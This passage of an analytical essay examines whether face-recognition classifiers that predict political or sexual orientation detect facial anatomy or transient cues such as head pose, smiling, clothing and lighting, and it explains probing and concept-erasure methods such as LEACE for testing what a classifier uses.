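The squared separation rises from 0.10 to 0.20, which is 27% of the descriptor's. Measuring the same features better could therefore nearly double their share, but most of the gap would remain. Measurement error could account for the whole gap only if the software's scores correlated as weakly as 0.37 with the true values (0.32 divided by 0.87).

This correction is rough. If the assistants made mistakes too, the software is better than 0.72 suggests and the correction should be smaller. But 0.72 is an average, and some expressions are much harder to recognise than others. Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers (2021), in *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, tested Face++ on 1,246 laboratory pictures of people posing an expression and on 1,387 stills from films. It classified 79% of the posed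 pictures correctly but only 32% of the stills, where guessing among the seven categories would give 14%. Of the stills it labelled as joy, 76% showed joy, but the equivalent figures for surprise and disgust were only 20% and 17%.

Kosinski singled out two expressions, surprise and disgust. Küntzler and colleagues suspect that when actors opened their mouths to speak, the software mistook this for surprise. People also open their mouths when they laugh, so some of the "surprised" liberals on Facebook may have been laughing. Profile pictures are probably easier to classify than film stills, since most people choose a clear picture and look at the camera. The 0.72 also came from real profile pictures, so the average error on them cannot have been enormous. The software could still have been much less accurate than average on surprise and disgust.

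There is good reason to doubt that better measurement explains everything. VGGFace2 was trained to ignore pose and expression, whereas Face++ has components built to measure them, so the descriptor is unlikely to record head angle more accurately. The case is less clear for expression, because Face++ reduces it to a few probabilities while the descriptor has 2,048 numbers. These could distinguish a smile that narrows the eyes from one that doesn't, or a crooked smile from an even one. Whether that counts as measuring the smile better or as using additional features depends on how finely we divide expressions into named features.

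A logistic regression on signed head angle also can't capture how directly someone faces the camera. If a left turn is recorded as −20 degrees and a right turn as +20, the single weight on the angle shifts the prediction in opposite directions, although both people are turned equally far from the camera. "Liberals face the camera more directly" is a claim about the size of the angle, so the regression can reflect this pattern only if its input is the absolute value of the angle. A readout on the descriptor avoids this problem if some direction in the descriptor already separates frontal from turned heads.

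Facial hair predicted politics barely better than chance, and measurement error can't explain this weak result. Kosinski's facial hair detector was nearly perfect on men and used the same descriptors as the political classifier.

Statistical significance cannot show whether the descriptor predicts better than the pose scores because it measures head pose more accurately or because it also captures other features. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that when measures are unreliable, the usual regression test often finds that one measure adds predictive power beyond another when it does not. In some of their simulations this happened almost every time, and error rates were highest in large samples with moderately reliable measures. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or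 competing predictors* (2025) argues that one such pattern, in which the harm does not grow steadily as a measure gets less reliable, is an artefact. It still warns that large samples make spurious findings easier to detect. With 108,018 people, even a little information about head pose that Face++ missed would make the descriptor look significantly better than the pose scores, so only the size of the gap can suggest that other features are involved.

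### The missing smile

The five expressions Kosinski lists are sadness, disgust, anger, surprise and fear. Happiness is not on the list, although Face++ measures it. *Extracting Emotions from Faces with Face++ (and Microsoft Azure)* (Küntzler, 2021), a tutorial on the service, shows its output for a photograph of Barack Obama. The seven scores add up to 100, with happiness at 99.937, fear at 0.063, and anger, disgust, sadness, surprise and "neutral" at zero.

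Without the happiness and neutral scores, a regression would have almost no way to tell a broad smile from a blank look. Obama's other five scores in this picture are zero except for 0.063 for fear, and an invented man with a completely blank face, who scores 100 for neutral, would have five zeros. Because the seven scores add up to 100, the remaining five determine the sum of happiness and neutral, but not how it divides between them. Less extreme faces might leave some traces, since a faint or odd smile may also raise another score, but the main contrast between happiness and neutral is lost.

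Kosinski thought this contrast was related to politics. VentureBeat's *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features* quotes notes he published alongside his article, in which he wrote that liberals smile more intensely and genuinely. He suggested that this gives them different wrinkles over time.

In *Conservatives report, but liberals display, greater happiness*, Wojcik, Hovasapian and colleagues (2015) studied 457 LinkedIn pictures of people who worked for organisations with a clear political leaning, such as Planned Parenthood on the liberal side and the Family Research Council on the conservative one. They scored activity in the muscles that lift the corners of the mouth and in the muscles around the eyes, which are more active in genuine smiles. Liberals smiled slightly more intensely, with a d of 0.18 for the smile overall and 0.20 for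 the eye muscles. After adjustment for gender and ethnicity, neither difference was significant at the 5% level, though the one for the eye muscles came close. Official portraits of members of Congress showed a similarly small difference in the same direction.

A d of 0.20 corresponds to an AUC of 56%. If smiling had been as informative on Facebook and independent of the other features, including it would have raised Kosinski's 59% to about 61%. Correcting for measurement error as well would have raised it to between 63% and 64%, which corresponds to a d² of 0.24, or 32% of the descriptor's. Another 18% disappears when age, sex and ethnicity are matched, so features with ordinary names could account for about half of the descriptor's squared separation in the Facebook sample. This estimate is generous because it assumes that none of these cues overlap.

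The other half comes to a d² of about 0.37. Many weak cues could account for this, but so could a single strong cue that ranked 67% of pairs correctly by itself. We therefore can't infer from the size of the gap that the missing features are numerous. We also can't infer that they lack names, because Kosinski's short list left out make-up, distance to the camera, lighting and picture quality, all of which have names.

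Kosinski concedes in the article's discussion that better estimates of a broader range of transient features, those that can change between pictures, "could fully account for the predictability of political orientation". He later told PsyPost, in *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces*, that much of the signal in profile pictures probably comes from self-presentation, expression, head orientation and other choices by the person in the photo. He also argues that whether the features are transient matters little for privacy, because few people could keep up a different expression or head position in every picture, even if they knew which ones revealed their politics.

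### A collar in the picture

Some of the missing features may not be on the face. Alexander Todorov, who co-wrote the essay on camera angles and sexual orientation, told reporters that pictures people post of themselves on dating sites contain many clues besides the face. As VentureBeat notes, Kosinski released his code and data but kept the images private, so outsiders can't measure further features in them.

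Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) report such a clue in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*. They used pictures that candidates in the 2017 Danish municipal elections had supplied to the national broadcaster, and labelled each one with the candidate's party. They started with 5,230 pictures and removed candidates of local parties without a clear ideology, then unusable pictures. The paper gives the number remaining as 3,323 in the abstract, 3,233 in the introduction and 3,288 in the methods. These totals differ by less than 3%, which does not affect the argument.

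The design removed several easy cues. The researchers trained separate networks for men and women, so sex could not serve as a cue. They excluded 118 candidates who did not look European, because this group leaned strongly left. They converted the pictures to greyscale, since red and blue stand for left and right in Danish politics, and rotated each face upright. Age remained a possible cue. The researchers started with VGG-16, a network already trained on millions of images, and continued training the network itself on the political labels, rather than using a fixed descriptor with a readout.

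The networks classified 61% of the men and 61% of the women correctly. These figures are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with Kosinski's AUCs. With two equally large classes, normally distributed scores and the best possible cut-off, 61% accuracy would correspond to an AUC of about 65%. But the classes may not have been equally large. Hedrih (2023), in *Scientists use deep learning algorithms to predict political ideology*, points out that the paper doesn't give the shares of left-wing and right-wing candidates. If one side made up more than 61% of the sample, always guessing that side would be more accurate than the networks. On a second sample, of members of the Danish parliament, the same networks classified 61% of the women and 57% of the men correctly.

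Rasmussen and colleagues drew heat maps, which colour the regions of a picture that mattered most to a network's output. The colour was mostly on the face for women, but much of it was outside the face for men, and whether a man wore a shirt collar, and what kind, seemed to matter. The pictures had been cropped to a square around the face, which left part of the neck and clothing visible. When the researchers cropped the men's pictures to the face alone and repeated the training, accuracy for men fell from 65% to 61%.

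This drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers set aside about 15% of the pictures for testing. If their exclusions affected men and women equally, about 340 of the test pictures showed men, so a drop of four percentage points is about 14 pictures. Training a network twice can produce a difference that large by chance. The second crop also removed everything else around the face, so even a real drop can't be attributed to collars alone. But the heat maps highlighted the collar before anyone measured the drop, and Danish conservatives and socialists could plausibly dress differently for an official picture.

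If collars did help the network, they show how unreliable it is to infer nameless features from a gap in accuracy. Suppose somebody had applied Kosinski's method to the first version of the Danish men's pictures, predicting party from pose and expression and comparing the result with the network's 65%. The collars' contribution would have been counted as unexplained, even though collars are easy to name. Kosinski cropped his pictures tightly, but Rasmussen and colleagues warn that standard crops leave in some non-facial information, so his 73% may include a contribution from clothing.

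### From the label to the output

Kosinski's 58% for head orientation measures the link between head angles and people's politics, and would be the same if he had never trained a classifier on the descriptors. Rasmussen and colleagues make the general point that a feature may differ between left-wing and right-wing people without the network having detected the difference. If the right-wing candidates in their photographs had tilted their heads toward one shoulder, for example, a regression on angles from the original images would have found it. But the researchers rotated every face upright before the network received it, so the network could hardly have used the tilt.

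They therefore correlated nameable features with the network's output, the predicted probability that a candidate is right-wing. They scored expressions with Microsoft's face-analysis service and used the ratio of face width to height as a measure of masculinity in men. To score attractiveness, they trained another network on 5,500 faces that 60 people had rated.

| Feature | Correlation with predicted right-wing ideology, men | Women |
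|---|---|---|
| Happy expression | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Neutral expression | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Attractiveness | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.11 |
| Masculinity | 0.02 (not significant) | not measured |

Happiness and neutrality have opposite correlations because nearly all candidates showed one or the other. Kosinski's list of expressions left out this contrast. In women, a contemptuous expression also correlated with a left-wing prediction (0.12), but such expressions were very rare and the researchers advise caution. All of these correlations are small. Happiness, with a correlation of 0.17, accounts for about 3% of the variation in how the network ranks the men, and attractiveness accounts for about 1% of the variation in women.

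Measurement error may again make the link look weaker than it is. The attractiveness network had a typical error of 0.64 points for women, on a scale from 0 to 4, while its scores for the female candidates had a standard deviation of only 0.28, so the true correlation could be well above 0.11. But the attractiveness network and the political one both started from VGG-16, so both might respond to something like soft lighting, which would make their outputs correlate even if attractiveness played no part.

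Correlating a feature with the output is an improvement because it connects the feature to the classifier's behaviour and not just to the label. For the Danish networks, the improvement may be smaller than it seems. The confidence interval for women's attractiveness runs from 0.04 to 0.18, a width that implies roughly 800 pictures, but the test set can have held only about 150 women. The correlations must therefore include many pictures on which the networks trained. A network's output on its training pictures partly repeats the labels it received, so a feature linked to the label can correlate with the output there even if the network would ignore it in a new picture.

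Even a correlation on fresh pictures wouldn't prove that the network uses the feature. A right-wing party might hire a photographer who asks everyone to smile and lights them softly, while a left-wing party's candidates send in their own snapshots. A network that responded only to the light would then give smiling candidates higher right-wing scores, but retouching a smile into a blank look without changing the light would not change the score. A correlation of zero wouldn't prove that the network ignores the feature either. If a wide face raised the score of young men and lowered that of older men, the two effects could cancel out across the sample.

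The link between smiling and politics also varies in direction. In the Danish pictures, smiling went with a right-wing prediction, but among the Americans whom Wojcik and colleagues studied, liberals smiled more. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that the Danish pattern may be peculiar to politicians, because smiling makes people look more attractive and attractiveness matters more to conservative candidates. Kosinski, by contrast, found that his readouts kept much of their accuracy when he moved them between countries and websites, with an average AUC of 68% on samples they had not been fitted to. The cues they rely on must therefore be linked to politics in much the same way among American, Canadian and British users. Some of these cues are surely age, sex and ethnicity, because he did not match the pairs on these traits in that test.

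## Does holding pose, expression and grooming fixed isolate what is left?

Kosinski compared predictions from measured features with predictions from the descriptor (59% against 73%), so his conclusion could be no more reliable than his measurements of those features. Another approach, control by design, is to hold the nameable features fixed. If everyone in a sample wears the same black T-shirt, a classifier can't use clothing to tell liberals from conservatives, so nobody has to measure clothing. Kosinski and colleagues did this with the 591 people they photographed in a laboratory.

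### 591 neutral faces

The researchers recruited participants at a private university, with an average age of 22. Participants put on a T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved any facial hair, wiped their faces until a fresh wipe came away clean, and held their hair back with headbands and pins. They sat upright against a plain background with the camera at eye level, breathed out slowly, relaxed their faces and closed their mouths. To make sure the head was not turned, the researchers checked that both ears looked the same size. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis then chose the best picture of each person and cropped it from the hairline to the chin.

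The researchers scored each participant from conservative to liberal using five questions about voting and attitudes. Most participants leaned left. Of the 589 who answered a question about party, 341 were Democrats and 49 were Republicans. The researchers adjusted the scores for age, gender and ethnicity, then used the descriptors to predict the adjusted scores.

The predictions correlated 0.22 with the adjusted scores (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.30), which accounts for about 5% of the variation. If both sets of numbers followed bell curves, the predictions would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 57% of the time. Age, gender and ethnicity alone reached 0.23, and adding the descriptor's predictions raised this to 0.31. Two completely separate sources of information would have reached 0.32, so almost none of the descriptor's information duplicated what demographics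 had already supplied.

Kosinski and colleagues convert the 72% AUC from the dating site into a correlation of 0.38. Subtracting the laboratory readout's 0.22 from this doesn't separate self-presentation from the face itself, because the laboratory readout had fewer than 600 people to learn from, nearly all young and most liberal. The researchers expect that a larger and more varied sample would have raised its accuracy.

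The readout also worked, though weakly, on unstandardised pictures. The researchers applied the version fitted on the 436 white participants to the official portraits of 3,401 legislators from the United States, Britain and Canada. Its predictions correlated 0.13 with party, equivalent to an AUC of about 57%. The correlation was 0.12 for women, 0.10 for men, 0.14 for smiling faces and 0.10 for unsmiling ones. Of the three countries, Britain had the lowest correlation, at 0.08.

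Kosinski and colleagues call this transfer remarkable because the readout had little chance to learn about anything that the laboratory held constant. That fairly describes what it learned, but it can still respond to other things in a new picture. Suppose it learned that conservatives have larger chins. In the laboratory, the camera is always at eye level, so a chin that looks large usually is large. In an official portrait, a chin may look large because the photographer held the camera low. If conservative politicians prefer that angle, the readout will rank them correctly for a reason that didn't exist in the laboratory. The faces of left-wing and right-wing politicians could also differ even if those of their voters did not, because, as the researchers point out, voters choose politicians partly by their looks.

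### The search for a cause

To find out what the readout relied on, Kosinski and colleagues first covered small squares of the 436 white participants' pictures, one at a time, and recorded how much the predictions changed. The changes were largest around the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip and the corners of the mouth. Covering hair or background had almost no effect, which suggests that the headbands and tight crop had worked. But knowing the location doesn't identify the feature, because the corners of two people's mouths, for example, can differ in shape, skin or muscle tension.

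The researchers then averaged the faces of the most liberal quarter and the most conservative quarter, separately for men and women. The averages looked almost identical, except that the liberals' noses and lips sat lower and their chins were smaller. This suggested a feature they could measure: lower-face size, the height of the lower face divided by the distance between the pupils. It correlated −0.14 with liberalism after adjustment for age and gender. They tested how well this and other nameable features predicted the politics of people left out of the fit:

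| Predictor | Correlation with adjusted political score |
|---|---|
| Face descriptor | 0.22 |
| Lower-face size | 0.11 |
| Body mass index (274 people) | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Colour of eyes and cheeks | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Six expression scores from Face++ | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Descriptor's predictions and lower-face size together | 0.21 |

The zero for expression is weaker evidence than it seems because, although the scores included happiness this time, everyone had been told to look blank. Software that sorts faces into broad categories may give nearly all such faces the same scores, and scores that barely vary can't predict much. A slight habitual tightness around the mouth could be visible in the picture without affecting the scores for anger or disgust. The colour test was also narrow, using only the average colour of small patches of eye and cheek. Its result is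 evidence against a general difference in skin tone or lighting, but the test would miss blemishes or skin texture.

The last row of the table shows that lower-face size is redundant once the descriptor's predictions are available. To see what follows from this, let p be the correlation of the descriptor's predictions with politics, q the correlation of the lower-face predictions with politics, and c the correlation between the two sets of predictions. The best weighted sum of the two then has a correlation R with politics, where

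R² = (p² + q² − 2pqc) / (1 − c²)

With p = 0.22 and q = 0.11, there is no gain when c = 0.5. The result is therefore what we would expect if the descriptor's predictions were moderately correlated with lower-face size and already included all its information about politics. But with c = 0.5, the predictions would still correlate about 0.19 with politics among people whose lower faces were the same size. So redundancy doesn't mean that lower-face size explains the descriptor's success, or even that the readout uses lower-face size rather than something correlated with it, such as jaw shape.

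The test also had little room to show a gain. If the two sets of predictions had been uncorrelated (c = 0), combining them would have raised the correlation only from 0.22 to 0.25.

Kosinski and colleagues conclude that algorithms and human brains probably rely on patterns "too subtle or intricate to be apparent or easily interpretable". They argue that people would already have noticed any obvious difference between liberal and conservative faces. This is plausible, but their evidence is that a short list of measurements failed. The list left out some ordinary candidates, such as eyebrow plucking, which a face wipe doesn't undo. Eyebrows were among the regions that mattered most when covered.

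### Can people see the difference?

If people could guess politics from the same photographs, the cues would at least be visible to them. The researchers showed the photographs to 1,026 online raters, who judged about five faces each. In the paper's summary, they report a correlation of 0.21 for people and 0.22 for the algorithm, which makes the two look equally good.

The 0.21 is the highest of 15 results. The researchers averaged the judgments of one rater per face, then two, and so on up to 15, but few faces had that many ratings:

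| Raters per face | Faces | Correlation with adjusted political score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 549 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 375 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 145 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 94 | 0.16 |
| 13 | 59 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.00 |

Averaging helps because the raters' errors partly cancel out. At best, when the errors are unrelated, averaging multiplies the correlation by the square root of the number of raters. Going from eight raters to 11 could raise 0.10 to about 0.12, and going from one to 11 could raise 0.02 to about 0.07. The rest of the jump to 0.21 probably comes from which 145 faces happened to have 11 ratings. The confidence interval, from 0.05 to 0.36, includes 0.12.

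Many raters also seem to have paid little attention. Those who said that a person tended to vote for liberals were, if anything, slightly more likely to say that the same person tended to vote for conservatives. More careful raters might do better, but this experiment suggests only that groups of people can perhaps see something in these faces, not that they match the algorithm.

### The dispute over dating photographs

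There had already been a similar argument about what remains after grooming and pose in studies of sexual orientation, which used pictures that people had chosen themselves. In 2018, Yilun Wang and Kosinski published *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans*, based on 35,326 pictures of white users of an American dating site. They used an older face-recognition network, VGG-Face, to turn each picture into a descriptor of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a logistic regression. With one picture per person, the regression ranked 81% of gay–straight pairs correctly for men and 71% for women. With five pictures per person, it ranked 91% and 83% correctly.

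Wang and Kosinski's composite pictures showed gay men with narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and lesbians with larger jaws than straight women. The researchers linked these differences to prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offered an everyday explanation for each difference. Camera angle could explain the differences in jaws and noses. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that prenatal hormones might give gay men sparser beards, but in the essay's survey, men attracted to men were less likely to have beards only when they were young. Those in their forties were as likely to have one as other men, which fits fashion better than hormones. Outdoor work could explain straight men's darker skin, since those under 31 were 39% more likely to work outdoors than gay men.

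For women, answers to the survey's seven questions about habits did almost as well as the classifier (70% against 71%). But two classifiers can have the same AUC while using entirely different cues. The essay also gives no comparable figure for men, on whom the original classifier did better.

Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, a reply to their critics, agree that gay and straight people groom themselves differently and that lesbians and straight men in their pictures wore more baseball caps. They make several arguments that the face itself matters too:

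- VGG-Face learned to recognise people across different pictures, so it should focus on features that stay the same. However, descriptors of this kind also retain pose, expression and glasses.
- The outline of the face alone gave an accuracy above 70% for men and above 60% for women. But the outline in a flat picture also changes with the camera angle, and a smile changes it too.
- The classifier did about as well on Facebook pictures, so the dating pictures can't have been unusually revealing. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, point out that the gay men in this sample had liked Facebook pages such as "I love being gay". They were open about their orientation and may have been signalling it in their pictures.

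Kosinski and Wang add that the threat to privacy is real even if grooming explains all of the classifier's results, because people make many grooming choices without thinking. This is a good argument about privacy, but it doesn't show whether the classifier detects anatomy.

Gelman and colleagues accept that the classifier separated the two groups, but they object to Wang and Kosinski's inferences about the origins of sexual orientation, saying the data provide no evidence on that question. Gay men's pictures were brighter, for instance, but this might come from photo filters. They also show why such a classifier would fail in ordinary life. If 4% of people are gay and a classifier labels 90% of each group correctly, only 27% of those it labels gay actually are.

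### Two replications

Kosinski and Wang count two later studies as successful replications. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis, used 20,910 dating pictures from many countries. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Where Do We Come From?*, a doctoral thesis, used 31,762 pictures of white users of an American site. Both found that descriptors predict sexual orientation, but each also predicted it from much cruder information:

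| Study | Input to the classifier | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yilun Wang and Kosinski | Face descriptor | 81% | 71% |
| Leuner | Face descriptor | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner | Positions of facial landmarks | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner | Picture shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels | 63% | 72% |
| Dawei Wang | Face descriptor | 66% | 70% |
| Dawei Wang | 12 scores for expression, pose, glasses and open eyes | 55% | 61% |

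Classifiers predicted sexual orientation as well from pictures of 25 coloured squares, in which no jaw or nose is visible, as from the measured positions of facial landmarks. Leuner suggests several possible causes, including make-up, lighting, studio photography and the way different websites compress pictures. The last is a serious problem for his data, because a classifier could do well by recognising the website. All of his straight users came from one site, while at least nine in ten of the pictures he downloaded of gay users came from two others, one for gay men and one for gay women.

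Leuner also tried to rule out particular cues. Balancing the numbers of men with and without facial hair lowered the AUC only from 68% to 67%, and balancing glasses had the same effect. Neither cue is essential, although many weak cues together could still explain the result. Leuner's claim that head pose is unrelated to sexual orientation doesn't fit his own table, in which sideways head tilt has a correlation of 0.16 with orientation in men. If tilt is normally distributed within each group, a correlation of that size would give an AUC of 59% from tilt alone.

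In another test, Leuner used six photographs in which the essay's three authors had each posed twice, changing the camera angle, glasses, make-up or facial hair to match gay or straight stereotypes. His three classifiers gave both pictures of each person the same label. He concluded that such changes make no difference to the classifiers. But a label changes only when the score crosses 0.5. A man whose score fell from 0.9 to 0.6 when he took off his glasses would keep his label, even though the glasses had a large effect on his score.

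The replications also differ from the original study in where they found the information. Wang and Kosinski's classifier did better on men, while Leuner's did better on women. The outline of the face predicted as well as or better than any other part in the original study, but it was among the weakest predictors in Leuner's. Differences between the samples could explain this, but a fixed anatomical difference should show up in roughly the same places each time.

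To look for cues outside the face, Dawei Wang covered the centre of every picture with larger and larger rectangles and fitted a new readout each time. Even when only the outermost 3.3% of the picture remained, the readout did better than chance. He also found that gay men's pictures were brighter than straight men's, and lesbians' were darker than straight women's, by about as much in the background as on the face. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that testosterone might darken straight men's skin, but that would not explain the darker backgrounds.

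These experiments show what information the pictures contain, but not that the original classifier used brightness or background, because Leuner and Dawei Wang fitted new readouts to the shrunken and covered pictures. Kosinski and Wang's heat maps suggested that the original classifier relied on the face. Still, the replications show that success on dating pictures can't be taken as evidence of anatomy, and Dawei Wang recommends using standardised laboratory photographs to study the shape of the face.

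### What control by design leaves open

The political study used such photographs, so its result is stronger. Jewellery, clothing, beards, photo filters and the choice of a flattering picture can't explain the 0.22, because none of them differed between participants. The main advantage of holding cues fixed, rather than subtracting features afterwards, is that it also rules out cues nobody thought to measure, such as the colour of a collar.

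Control by design works only for factors that were actually constant. Kosinski and colleagues concede that head orientation might still have played some role. They averaged each face's descriptor with that of its mirror image, which cancels out a turn to the left or right but not a raised chin, and raising the chin changes how large the lower face looks. They expect the effect to be small because head orientation correlated only 0.10 with politics in ordinary profile pictures, where heads vary much more. This is reasonable, although lower-face size, the only nameable feature they found to matter, correlated just 0.11. They suggest three-dimensional scans as a better control.

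Participants still differed in body weight, skin condition, eyebrows and sun damage, which a T-shirt and a headband can't equalise. Some of these are hard to change before a photograph, so they count as stable in the researchers' sense, but they aren't bone structure. What is left after the controls could therefore be any mixture of the things that still varied.

Even a confirmed difference in bone structure wouldn't show that biology shapes political views. Kosinski and colleagues describe three ways faces and politics could become linked. People might treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he comes to see himself that way. Something else, such as genes, hormones or social class, might influence both. Or political and personal habits might change the face through diet, alcohol and sunlight. They cite twin studies in which genes account for more than half of the variation in both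 facial features and political orientation, but that could be true even if no gene affects both traits.

Family background is another possible link. The researchers repeated their analysis on white participants alone and again got 0.22, which argues against broad ethnic differences as the explanation. But "white" includes people of Irish, Italian and Russian descent. If such groups differ slightly in both average jaw shape and politics, a readout can use jaw shape to predict how people vote even though it doesn't affect their vote.

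## How can one test whether a classifier uses a given feature?

Liberals and conservatives hold their heads differently in profile pictures, and face descriptors retain head pose. A readout could therefore use head pose to predict politics, but these two facts don't show that it does. To find out, a researcher has to change the pose in the descriptor or the photograph and measure how the score changes.

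An invented descriptor of two numbers shows the difference between containing information and using it. Let t be −1 for a head turned left and +1 for a head turned right, and let l be −1 for dim light and +1 for bright light. All four combinations are equally common, and the network computes

first number = t + l

second number = l

Subtracting the descriptor's second number from its first gives t, so a probe with weights 1 and −1 recovers head turn without error. Whether a readout uses head turn depends on its own weights. A readout with weights 0 and 1 returns l, which stays the same when the head turns. If the weights are 1 and 0, it returns t + l, which rises by 2 when the head turns from left to right. In general, if turning the head changes the descriptor by a vector a, here (2, 0), the weighted sum computed by a readout with weights w changes by w·a. The readout uses head turn unless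 w·a is zero.

### What a successful probe shows

The probe's weights are a poor guide to a, so comparing them with the readout's weights is not a reliable test. In the example, the second number contains nothing about head turn, but the probe gives it a weight of −1 to cancel the lighting in the first number. The readout that returns only l overlaps with this probe, so a researcher who compared the two sets of weights could wrongly conclude that the readout uses head turn. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports the same problem in trained probes. Even in a setup designed to favour learning only the concept's own features, the probe gave some weight to others.

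A probe can also score well because of what it learns itself, rather than what the classifier has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes testing each probe on a control task whose labels are random, so only the probe could have learned them. For faces, a researcher could toss a coin to label each person "left" or "right", fit the probe on some pictures of each person, and test it on other pictures of the same people. Because descriptors identify people well, a flexible probe might succeed by memorising each person's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. In the paper's tests on language models, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech.

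High selectivity still shows only that the information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property from the language model BERT and how much that property mattered to the model's task. They proposed removing the property from the representation and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

### Removing a direction from the descriptor

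Concept erasure does this by removing the information that lets a probe read a named property. The simplest version makes one probe useless. Suppose the probe has weights v. We subtract a multiple c of v from the descriptor z and choose c so that the probe returns zero:

v·(z − cv) = 0, so c = (v·z)/(v·v)

A bright picture of a head turned right has the descriptor z = (2, 1), and the probe's weights are v = (1, −1). Then v·z = 1 and v·v = 2, so c = (v·z)/(v·v) = ½. Subtracting cv from z leaves (1.5, 1.5), for which the probe returns zero. This step projects the descriptor onto the probe's nullspace, which is the set of vectors for which the probe returns zero.

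A new probe can still recover some of the information. After the projection, the two pictures of heads turned right have the values −0.5 and 1.5 in both entries, while those of heads turned left have −1.5 and 0.5. Ranking the pictures by either entry puts three of the four right-left pairs in the correct order, an AUC of 75%.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the procedure in *Null It Out*. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a new probe after each projection and removes its direction too, until no linear probe does better than guessing. They tested it on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. At first a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. However, every round removes a dimension, and in the two-number example the second round turns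 all four descriptors into (0, 0), which erases the lighting as well.

*LEACE* (2023) shows why one well-chosen direction can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average descriptor. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the descriptor's entries, so groups with the same average descriptor also have the same average score. Replacing all the scores with that average cannot increase the expected error under the usual convex measures of error, so a constant guess does at least as well.

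In the example, the average descriptors are (−1, 0) for heads turned left and (1, 0) for heads turned right. They differ along the first axis, whereas the probe's weights point along (1, −1). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed the difference between averages in a single projection. This prevented linear classifiers from recovering the feature about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method did, and disturbed the remaining information less.

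LEACE goes further and finds the smallest change that makes the averages equal. For a yes-or-no property, its formula reduces to

z′ = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The fraction estimates the property from the whole descriptor, and multiplying it by δ gives the part of the descriptor to subtract. Here the fraction is t/2 and δ is (2, 0), so LEACE subtracts (t, 0) and leaves (l, l).

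| Photograph | Original | Probe's direction removed | Difference of averages removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, dim | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Left, bright | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Right, dim | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Right, bright | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The result of the test depends on how we remove the feature. The readout with weights 1 and 0 originally returns t + l. After LEACE it returns l, so it has lost exactly the contribution of head turn. If we instead remove the difference of averages, it returns zero for every picture, and we would wrongly attribute the lighting's contribution to head turn.

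Results from real networks also depend on the erasure method. To erase parts of speech from BERT, *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the iterative method removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. The paper also erased parts of speech at every layer of a language model, LLaMA 7B, and measured its prediction error in bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, its value without any intervention. Erasing parts of speech raised it to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older eraser. The model clearly relied on parts of speech, but the older method would have greatly exaggerated how much.

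A researcher must also decide whether to refit the readout after erasing a feature. When *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and refitting raised it to 78.1%. A refitted readout can use other features in place of the erased one, so refitting tests whether the feature is necessary for the task. Testing whether an existing classifier uses a feature such as head pose requires keeping its readout fixed.

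Linear erasure usually leaves nonlinear traces of a feature. In the word-vector experiment, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four general-purpose image networks' representations of celebrity photographs. On new pictures, linear probes recovered the erased attributes with AUCs of only 54% to 55%, but neural networks reached 86% to 90%. These traces are a serious problem for privacy, but much less of one for testing Kosinski's logistic regression, which can use only a weighted sum of its inputs. They would matter for the test if the readout were itself a neural network.

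### When pose goes together with something else

Correlated features are a bigger problem for the test. Suppose that three-quarters of the pictures of heads turned right are now bright, and three-quarters of those turned left are dim. The group averages then also differ in lighting, δ becomes (3, 1), and LEACE leaves l − t/2 in both entries. The earlier readout that returned only l now gives a bright picture of a head turned right a score of 0.5 instead of 1, and a bright picture of a head turned left 1.5 instead of 1. This readout never used head turn, but after LEACE its scores for equally bright pictures depend on head turn.

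He and colleagues prove a general version of this result for properties associated with the label the classifier predicts. After LEACE, every linear score has the same average in both property groups. If such a score still predicts the label, its average must differ between the property groups within at least one label class.

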